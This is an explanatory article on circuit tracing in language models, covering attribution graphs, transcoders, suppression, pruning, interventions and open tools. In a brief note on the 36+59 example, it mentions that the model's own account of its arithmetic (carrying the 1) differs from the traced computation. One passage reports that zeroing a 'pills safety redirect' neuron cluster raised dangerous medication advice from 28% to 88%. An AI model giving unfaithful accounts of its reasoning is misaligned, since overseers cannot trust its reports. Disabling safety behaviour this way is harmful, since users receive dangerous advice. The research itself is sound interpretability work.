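# Circuit tracing in language models: competing computations and suppression

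## How a language model scores its next word, and what a circuit is

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a neural network arrived at a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside such networks in terms a person can follow. For a language model, a researcher picks one prompt and one possible next word and traces the computation that connects them. The result is a graph whose nodes are parts of the computation and whose edges record how much each part raises or lowers the next, ending at the scores of the words the model could output. Such graphs often show several computations running at once, some supporting the same answer and some supporting different ones. They also show parts of the network that mainly lower an answer's score.

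### From tokens to scores

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all current language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers.

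Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than replacing it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of the transformer around this stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the network do this.

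Each layer has two blocks. The first contains the attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), the only parts that move information from one token position to another. Each head has two separable circuits. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit determines how much the head draws from each position. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. The OV ("output" and "value") circuit determines what the head moves, by multiplying the vector at each position by a fixed matrix W_OV. The head then adds the weighted sum of these products, Σ_j a_ij x_j W_OV, to the stream at the current position i, where x_j is the vector at position j and the weights a_ij come from the QK circuit alone. Two heads can therefore attend to the same earlier word, with one raising that word's chance of coming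 next and the other lowering it.

The second block, the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream using its own input weights, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The nonlinearity lets the MLP compute things that no weighted sum could, but it also makes MLPs hard to trace.

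After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one raw score per token, the token's logit. Because the final stream is a sum, every logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out: a token's logit is a contribution from the original token vector, plus one from every attention head, plus one from every MLP. Any of these can be negative. (Models also rescale the stream before using it, so the sum is exact only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant, which is the usual practice.)

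### Why outputs compete

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so a token with logit z_i gets the probability e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Since the probabilities sum to 1, one token's probability can rise only if another's falls.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits of 3, 2 and 0. Some part of the network then lowers A's logit by 2 without changing the others.

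| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.24 |
| B | 2 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 |

B now has the highest logit only because A's logit fell. B's logit is still 2, and its odds against C are still about 7.4 to 1.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Lowering A's logit by 2 therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as raising both B's and C's by 2, and we can't tell from the output alone which happened. The distinction is easier to defend with a real vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because "this head lowers one token" is a much simpler description than "this head raises the other 49,999 by the same amount". Either description still requires looking at the head itself. Because a uniform shift in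 the logits doesn't affect the probabilities, researchers often measure the difference between two tokens' logits, which the shift also leaves unchanged.

Something close to the three-token example happens in real models. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could recall the fact (Apple) or copy the false statement (Google), and in 96% of cases it gave the copied word the higher probability. The attention heads that favoured the fact did so by lowering the false word's logit, and did little to raise the true word's. A reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 small and in the much larger Pythia 6.9B. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, recall and copying still competed, but the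 competition started later in the network and depended more on the final layers.

### Why neurons are hard to read, and what a feature is

Knowing that a neuron added 0.4 to a logit explains little unless one also knows what the neuron responds to, and neurons often respond to several different things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections.

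The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to store five properties, of differing importance, in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own dimension, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions in the pentagon overlap, so one active property looks like faint activity in others, but if properties rarely occur together, this interference adds less error than leaving some of them out. Networks with more dimensions can store many more properties with little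 interference, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The idea that large language models do the same thing is an extrapolation from these small networks, though it fits the observation that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large models.

If superposition is right, the meaningful units are directions, and a single neuron is a mixture of several. Researchers call these units features but have not quite settled on a definition. The 2022 paper considered three: any function of the input, any property a human would recognise, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. It leaned towards the third, while acknowledging that this definition is slightly circular. In practice, researchers look for features by training a second network, called a sparse dictionary. It has many more units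 than the original network has dimensions, and a penalty keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Researchers then interpret each unit by reading the texts on which it is active. One such unit for GPT-2 small responds most directly to the tokens "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it can reasonably be called a feature for Polish and similar surnames.

A circuit is a set of a model's parts, such as features, attention heads or neurons, and the weighted connections through which they produce some behaviour. A pathway is one chain of those connections from input to output.

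Neurons may be better units for tracing circuits than they seemed for several years. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that make a verb agree with its subject ("the parents *are*", "the parent *is*"). They measured the activations of individual neurons instead of the MLP's summed output, which much earlier work had used, and that change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of scoring each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. This circuit was as compact as the ones they found with dictionary features. The result doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has one clean meaning, and agreement in template sentences is a simple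 task. But a dictionary, which introduces its own errors, no longer looks necessary for tracing circuits.

### Two kinds of suppression

A feature adds a vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. It suppresses a token, lowering the token's logit, if this vector points away from the token's column in the unembedding matrix. It can also suppress a later feature, lowering that feature's activation, if the vector points away from the direction that feature responds to.

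Suppressing a token's logit directly reduces support for that token. Suppressing another feature can reduce or increase support for a token, depending on whether that feature would have promoted the token or held it back. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Features that track an opening English quotation mark suppress other features that in turn suppress the English word "large", so the quotation-mark features indirectly support the word. Because an inactive feature can't be suppressed any further, a negative connection may matter a great deal on one prompt and not at all on the next.

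A token's probability can also fall without any suppression if another token's logit rises. A low probability is therefore poor evidence that the network suppressed that token.

All of this happens inside the network when it runs normally, whereas an intervention is something a researcher does to the network. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, force a group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation and observe the effect on other features and on the output. Papers often use "suppress" or "inhibit" for both, which can be confusing. If an answer disappears when a researcher forces a feature down, the feature *supports* that answer, while a feature that suppresses an answer would bring it back when forced down.

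### What "competing hypotheses" can mean

Saying that a model "weighs hypotheses" can mean three things. In the weakest sense, features for two possibilities are active on the same prompt. For example, given a description of a pregnant patient's symptoms, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for preeclampsia (a blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy) and, less prominently, features for disease of the bile ducts and gallbladder. These features need not compete, since two diagnoses can recommend the same next question. In a stronger sense, separate pathways raise the logits of different tokens, so they compete in the softmax even if neither pathway affects the other. In the strongest sense, the features for one possibility suppress the features for the other before any effect on the logits.

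A spread of output probabilities establishes none of these, so finding out whether a model computed rival answers requires tracing the computation. The clearest example is the simplest model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in 2021, a transformer with no layers, which only turns the current token into a vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". After "the", it will spread its probability over thousands of nouns and adjectives, but that spread comes from a single matrix product, with no rival computations behind it. Nor does a consistent winner show that the model computed only one answer. In the prompts about Apple and Google, the copied word nearly always came out ahead, yet the logits of both words climbed through the layers of GPT-2 small, from below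 1 to around 15.

### A short history of circuits

The study of circuits began with image models. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that features and the weights between them form circuits that people can understand, and worked through examples in InceptionV1. A neuron that detects a curve gets positive weights from earlier detectors of similarly oriented curves and negative weights from detectors of opposed ones. They also found two mirrored pathways that compete over three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast, and then both feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

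Researchers next studied circuits in language models, at first using larger components. The 2021 framework dealt mostly with toy transformers that had attention heads and no MLPs, because MLPs had proved much harder to interpret. In 2023 Wang and colleagues described a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence, and Hanna and colleagues described how the same model handles "greater than". The parts of these circuits were whole heads and MLP layers. But a head or a layer does many unrelated jobs across different texts, so we can infer little about what it does elsewhere from its role in one circuit.

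Dictionary features offered finer parts, but a single feature usually involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one feature through an MLP to another became unmanageable. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by using transcoders, sparse networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. They trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to re-examine the greater-than circuit. In a blind test on one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, the older kind of dictionary.

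Anthropic extended the approach in two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), set out the method and introduced the attribution graphs described at the start, mainly using a small 18-layer model. The companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features, and reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for drawing these graphs on models whose weights anyone can download, starting with Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. By 2026 some of the work had returned to neurons. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits of MLP neurons, groups the neurons by role, and automatically writes a description of each group, which people had to do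 themselves in the 2025 papers.

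## How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph in four steps. They first train a dictionary of features to imitate the model's MLP layers, then substitute it for those layers and correct its errors on the chosen prompt. Next, they calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one. Finally, they remove whatever has little effect on the output. A researcher then groups the remaining features and tests the result by changing features inside the original model.

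### Training a cross-layer transcoder

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but it can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc,ℓ is the direction that one feature responds to. Multiplying it by the stream gives the feature's input, or pre-activation. The JumpReLU function turns this into zero unless it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The features' joint attempt at the output of the MLP in layer ℓ is then

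ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

The decoder matrices W_dec,k→ℓ hold the vectors that features write. A feature in layer 3 has a separate vector for each layer from layer 3 to the last.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the attempt and the MLP's true output y_ℓ, added up over layers:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

The other is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero:

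L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

Here i runs over the features of a layer, W_dec,ℓ,i is all of feature i's output vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly a count of active features. The penalty includes the size of the output vectors because otherwise the transcoder could avoid almost all of it by making every activation tiny and every output vector huge.

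The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's dictionary had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%. Training takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 (a high-end Nvidia chip) for a modest dictionary on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for a larger one on the 9-billion-parameter version.

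Features are allowed to write across layers because models repeat the same information from layer to layer. In many models the residual stream grows in magnitude as it passes through the layers, so information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 replace them all. Paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

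The shorter, cross-layer graph may also misrepresent how the model works. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing one another. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it happens in the real model, the cross-layer transcoder reaches the right output through different steps than the model does.

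### From the replacement model to the local one

The replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions instead of the MLP outputs and keeps the original attention heads. It only roughly matches the original model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token was the same as the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, since it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But reconstruction errors also compound, because each layer's features read a residual stream that earlier errors have already distorted.

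For a single prompt, researchers can remove the mismatch. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the denominators the model uses to rescale the stream, and the gap between each MLP's true output and its reconstruction. They then fix the patterns and denominators at their recorded values and add each gap back as a constant. This produces the local replacement model, whose activations and logits all exactly equal the original's on this prompt.

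The two models match by construction, so the match is not evidence that they work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the two models respond alike when someone changes a feature, must be tested separately, by experiment.

Freezing makes the model simple enough to analyze because the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Because of freezing, the graph can show what an attention head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word.

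### Calculating the edges

The graph has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features (a feature active at two token positions counts as two nodes), the reconstruction errors, and the logits of likely next tokens. Token and error nodes have only outgoing edges. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the "virtual weight" between the two. It is virtual because the network contains no such number. It has to be worked out from everything that lies between the features:

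w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. The vector d_{s,ℓ} is what s writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and e_t is the direction that t responds to. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the source's position to the target's. If both features are at the same position and no head is involved, J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged apart from the fixed rescaling, and the weight is a plain dot product. If a head carries the information from another position, J_ℓ includes that head's attention weight times its output-value matrix. An edge doesn't include effects that pass through a third feature. Those effects appear as paths of two or more edges.

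The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation. The encoder takes a dot product with the residual stream, which is the sum of everything written to it so far. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each contribution gets its own number. An attention head with frozen attention only copies and multiplies what was already in the stream, so its output splits up in the same way. Tracing the contributions back to the start leaves only tokens, earlier features and errors as sources. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, and the computation needed to build a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

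A small invented graph shows how positive and negative edges combine. Feature F receives input from two sources, P and Q. P has an activation of 2.0 and a virtual weight of +0.9 to F, so its edge is +1.8. Q has an activation of 3.0 and a virtual weight of −0.5, so its edge is −1.5. The edges sum to +0.3, so if F's threshold is zero, its activation is 0.3. If F also has a weight of +2 to a token's logit, it adds 0.6 to that logit.

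| Activation of Q | Edge from Q to F | Sum of F's inputs | Activation of F | Edge from F to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +1.8 | 1.8 | +3.6 |
| 3.0 | −1.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| 4.0 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0 | F is not in the graph |

When Q is 3.0, feature F is weakly active and appears in the graph with two large inputs that nearly cancel, which makes the conflict visible. When Q rises to 4.0, F becomes inactive, so it and all its edges drop out of the graph. Q now lowers the token's logit by 3.6 instead of 3.0, but the graph no longer shows this effect. A graph of active features can therefore show partial suppression but miss complete suppression, a limit that comes up again with default circuits.

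The arithmetic still works for a silent feature. Partly for this reason, *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts circuit tracing to image generators, breaks down the pre-activation rather than the activation. A researcher who already suspects that F matters can calculate its inputs and find the −2.0, but it is hard to know which of millions of silent features to check.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues score every node by its influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect. They first replace each edge with its absolute value and then divide the edges coming into each node by their total, so that these become shares that sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with one row for each target and one column for each source. (These are shares, unlike the signed edges A_{s→t} above.)

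An entry of A is the strength of a one-step path. An entry of A² adds up all two-step paths between two nodes, each with a strength equal to the product of its edges, and A³ does the same for three steps. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The series ends, because edges only run forward through the network and no path can be longer than the network is deep. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by (I − A) cancels everything except I, so that sum equals (I − A)^-1, and hence

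B = (I − A)^-1 − I

A single matrix inversion therefore replaces a search through every path. A node's importance is its entry in the row of B for the output token. If the graph has several output tokens, the node's importance is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

Taking absolute values hides whether a node raises or lowers the logit. Suppose that in the invented graph P also has a direct edge of +0.4 to the logit, alongside F's +0.6. F then supplies 60% of the logit's input, and P directly supplies the other 40%. P and Q supply 55% and 45% of F's input, since their edges to F have absolute values of 1.8 and 1.5. P's importance is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.73, and Q's is 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27. Both scores are positive, although P raises the logit and Q lowers it.

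The score also underrates Q. Removing Q would let F rise to 1.8 and raise the logit by 3.0. Removing P would turn F off and lower the logit by only 1.0, because F can't fall below zero. Q matters more by that test, but the score gives it only a share of the small net amount that F passes on. In a real graph, a strong suppressor could fall below the cut for the same reason. Ameisen and colleagues mention another option, setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values, which would give purely suppressive nodes no importance. The ranking loses the signs, but edges that survive pruning keep them in the drawn graph.

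The algorithm sorts the nodes by importance and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way with a cut of 98%. These defaults typically leave a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose them by hand, to make graphs that a person could read. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG", they compared four node thresholds:

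| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes shown in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes, with influential nodes given more weight. The replacement score, a stricter measure, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Both use the unsigned shares, so a completeness of 0.70 doesn't mean that the graph accounts for 70% of a token's logit.

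### Naming features and making supernodes

After pruning, a researcher has to work out what the nodes represent. For each feature, the interface shows the passages of text that activate it most and the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and those in late layers often promote one, so both are fairly easy to name. Features in the middle layers are harder to name, and the names can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features when they studied addition, where they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For example, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

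Many features in a graph have nearly the same function. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG", and three of the features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers merge them into one supernode. They make other supernodes from features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to examine. As a rule, the members of a supernode should promote each other and affect later nodes with the same sign. If a supernode mixed promoting and suppressing features, their effects would partly cancel, and the simplified graph would hide a conflict present in the full one.

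The finished diagram for "DAG" has a box for each word. These lead to boxes such as "say D_" and "say _A", then to "say DA_" and "say DAG", and finally to the logit. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features into such boxes automatically, by clustering them on their output vectors or their edges, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. The boxes therefore depend partly on judgement, and another researcher could draw a different diagram from the same graph.

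### Intervening on a feature

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and observe whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. In the invented graph, setting Q to zero should make F stronger, and setting P to zero should turn F off.

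If a researcher changes a cross-layer feature by adding a multiple of its output vector at every layer it writes to while the model runs, the effect may be counted twice. The change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change that the researcher then adds at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record its MLP outputs. They then choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be if only the feature's activation had changed, and hold the outputs at those values. After that range, the MLPs run freely, while the attention patterns stay as they were in the normal run.

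The intervention can't cause further changes in the MLPs within its range of layers, so the choice of the last layer matters. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through the "say" features, which are in layer 13 and beyond. If the range ends before layer 13, the "say" features can respond, and the logit for "DAG" drops. Ending the range at a later layer covers more of the "say" features and shrinks the effect. For each supernode, the researchers tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the logit.

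Researchers also choose the strength of the change. Setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the output, so the standard intervention in the "DAG" experiments multiplied a supernode's activations by −1. Doing this to "say _A", a supernode with a single feature, had only a minor effect on the logit, so it needed a factor of −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that large factors are necessary because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism it targets. The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads. This includes the knock-on effects, but each round of encoding and decoding adds error.

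### Open tools and per-layer transcoders

In May 2025 Anthropic announced a library that lets outsiders carry out all of these steps except training. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. By default, a graph covers the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those account for 95% of the probability. A user can also trace the difference between two logits, which works well for comparing rival answers. The library keeps the decoder matrices on disk until it needs them, so it can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics card. Earlier open tools had stopped at 2 billion.

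Hanna and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's best-known experiments on Gemma 2 2B. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave Austin a probability of 44%, and the graph contained a group of Texas features. In a constrained intervention on layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland to ten times their original value. Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%.

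For most of the larger models, the available dictionaries are per-layer transcoders, which are easier to train. In a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features needs roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters. Per-layer transcoders also simplify the edge formula. Each source writes at only one layer, so the virtual weight is a single product of decoder, frozen model and encoder, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out for models that take images as well as text. However, per-layer graphs are longer and explain less. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, though their completeness scores were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Even at equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found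 cross-layer transcoders at least as good on the measures they tried.

The choice of models has grown since. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Users who want to train their own transcoders need other software, such as *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for cross-layer transcoders. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make a graph in a browser, now also hosts graphs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features and show why those features attend where they do.

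### Tracing on neurons

All of these graphs depend on a good dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, lists this dependence and the cost of training among the method's drawbacks. Arora and colleagues, whose small circuit for verb agreement came up earlier, use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of dictionary features. This requires no training, and their graphs have no error nodes because nothing has to be reconstructed.

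The calculation for neurons resembles the one for transcoders, but it must also account for the MLP's nonlinearity, which transcoder features bypass. Arora and colleagues freeze the nonlinear function by treating it as multiplication by the factor it applied on this prompt. They also freeze attention and normalisation. Where the MLP multiplies two signals together, they halve the gradient so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the output in this simplified model. For the Dallas question, they used the sum of the five largest logits as the output and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it. As stated, this rule excludes a neuron that lowers all five logits, but it could include one that lowers Austin's logit while raising others among the five.

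Signs need more care with neurons than with transcoder features because a neuron's activation, unlike a feature's, can be negative. An edge that makes a negative activation more negative strengthens the neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues therefore convert each edge into a "flow", the amount of the final output that passes along it. In the invented graph, the flow to the logit through F would be +3.6 from P and −3.0 from Q, which add up to F's 0.6. Unlike the importance score used for pruning transcoder graphs, flow distinguishes promotion from suppression.

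For the Dallas question, tracing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in this way gave 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups Anthropic found in a different model with a different kind of unit. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Changing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

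This seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons. But their comparison set all neuron activations below a cutoff to zero, which discards part of the computation. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the obvious control, the same tracing method with the neurons left intact. Still, 257 nodes for a two-step question are more than a person can easily read. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks beyond single prompts for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

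### Automatic grouping

By 2026, annotation by hand had become the slowest step, taking a researcher one to two hours per graph. *ADAG* automates it for neuron graphs by describing each neuron with two lists of numbers. One records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. A clustering algorithm then groups the neurons, counting two as similar only if both lists agree, partly to keep neurons with opposite effects apart. With 16 clusters, only 0.1% of the pairs that shared a cluster had entirely opposing effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

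On the Dallas question, this procedure produced some clusters that promote the answer and others that suppress it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives Austin a probability of 96.5%. Setting a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised Oklahoma to 22.1%. Silencing a cluster that lowers the logits of southern capitals raised Austin to 98.4%, a small change but in the direction expected for suppression.

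The effect was larger with a prompt that got the same model to give dangerous advice about taking pills in 28% of its responses. Setting a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised that rate to 88%, but also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each feature and then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. They tested the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and it found a supernode for the unstated middle step in 97. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for that step but the method missed them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.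 Setting the middle-step supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

Unlike *ADAG*, this method ignores the edges, so it can group a promoting feature and a suppressing feature on the same topic into one supernode. Patel and colleagues also found that its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the structure already found by hand. The method seems better suited to finding graphs worth a closer look than to explaining how the features in them compete.

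A group of features may not do what its label suggests, even if the label is plausible. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tested this with Gemma 2 2B. The method runs related prompts through the model, groups features by how they respond, and then swaps one group for another, for example by turning down the features for one state and turning up those for another. Across 2,450 pairs of states, these swaps led the model to give the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for the features with the highest importance scores. The 72.8% is generous because a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, at whatever strength a search found best, but the random features had the same advantages. The method did much worse on paintings, where 18.9% of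 swaps produced the intended painter's first name.

With Dallas as the target, Birardi and Paulo could also compare their automatic groups with groups made by people. The automatic groups redirected the answer to Austin from 40 of the 49 other states, and the human-made groups did so from 38. The automatic groups for the Dallas graph contained 458 features and had a completeness of 0.83, while the human annotator used 21 features and reached 0.70.

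## Parallel pathways that add up to one answer

In many attribution graphs, several pathways lead to the same token. Each may supply a different part of the answer, or two may reach the same answer by different routes. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced both kinds in a sum, a question about a state capital and a sentence about an athlete.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. They looked at the features active at the "=" sign, where attention heads have brought together information about both numbers. To see what each feature responds to, they plotted its activation when the model adds every pair of numbers below 100, with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to the size of the total appears as a diagonal stripe, and one that responds to last digits as a regular grid of dots.

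The graph contains pathways of different precision. One uses approximate values, running from a feature for "add something near 57" to one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and then to one for "the sum is near 92". In another, which uses only the last digits, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature (the underscore stands for any digit), which activates "the sum ends in 5". A third pathway has a precision between the two.

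Neither the rough size nor the last digit is enough. If "near 92" means anything from 88 to 97, it leaves ten candidates, and "ends in 5" leaves 5, 15, 25 and so on. Only 95 is on both lists. The pathways meet in a feature for sums ending in 95, and they also raise the logit of 95 directly. (Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as schools teach it.)

To test the graph, the researchers multiplied groups of features by −1 in the original model. Suppressing either last-digit input weakened everything later in the last-digit pathway but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size inputs did the reverse. This is good evidence that the two pathways run separately.

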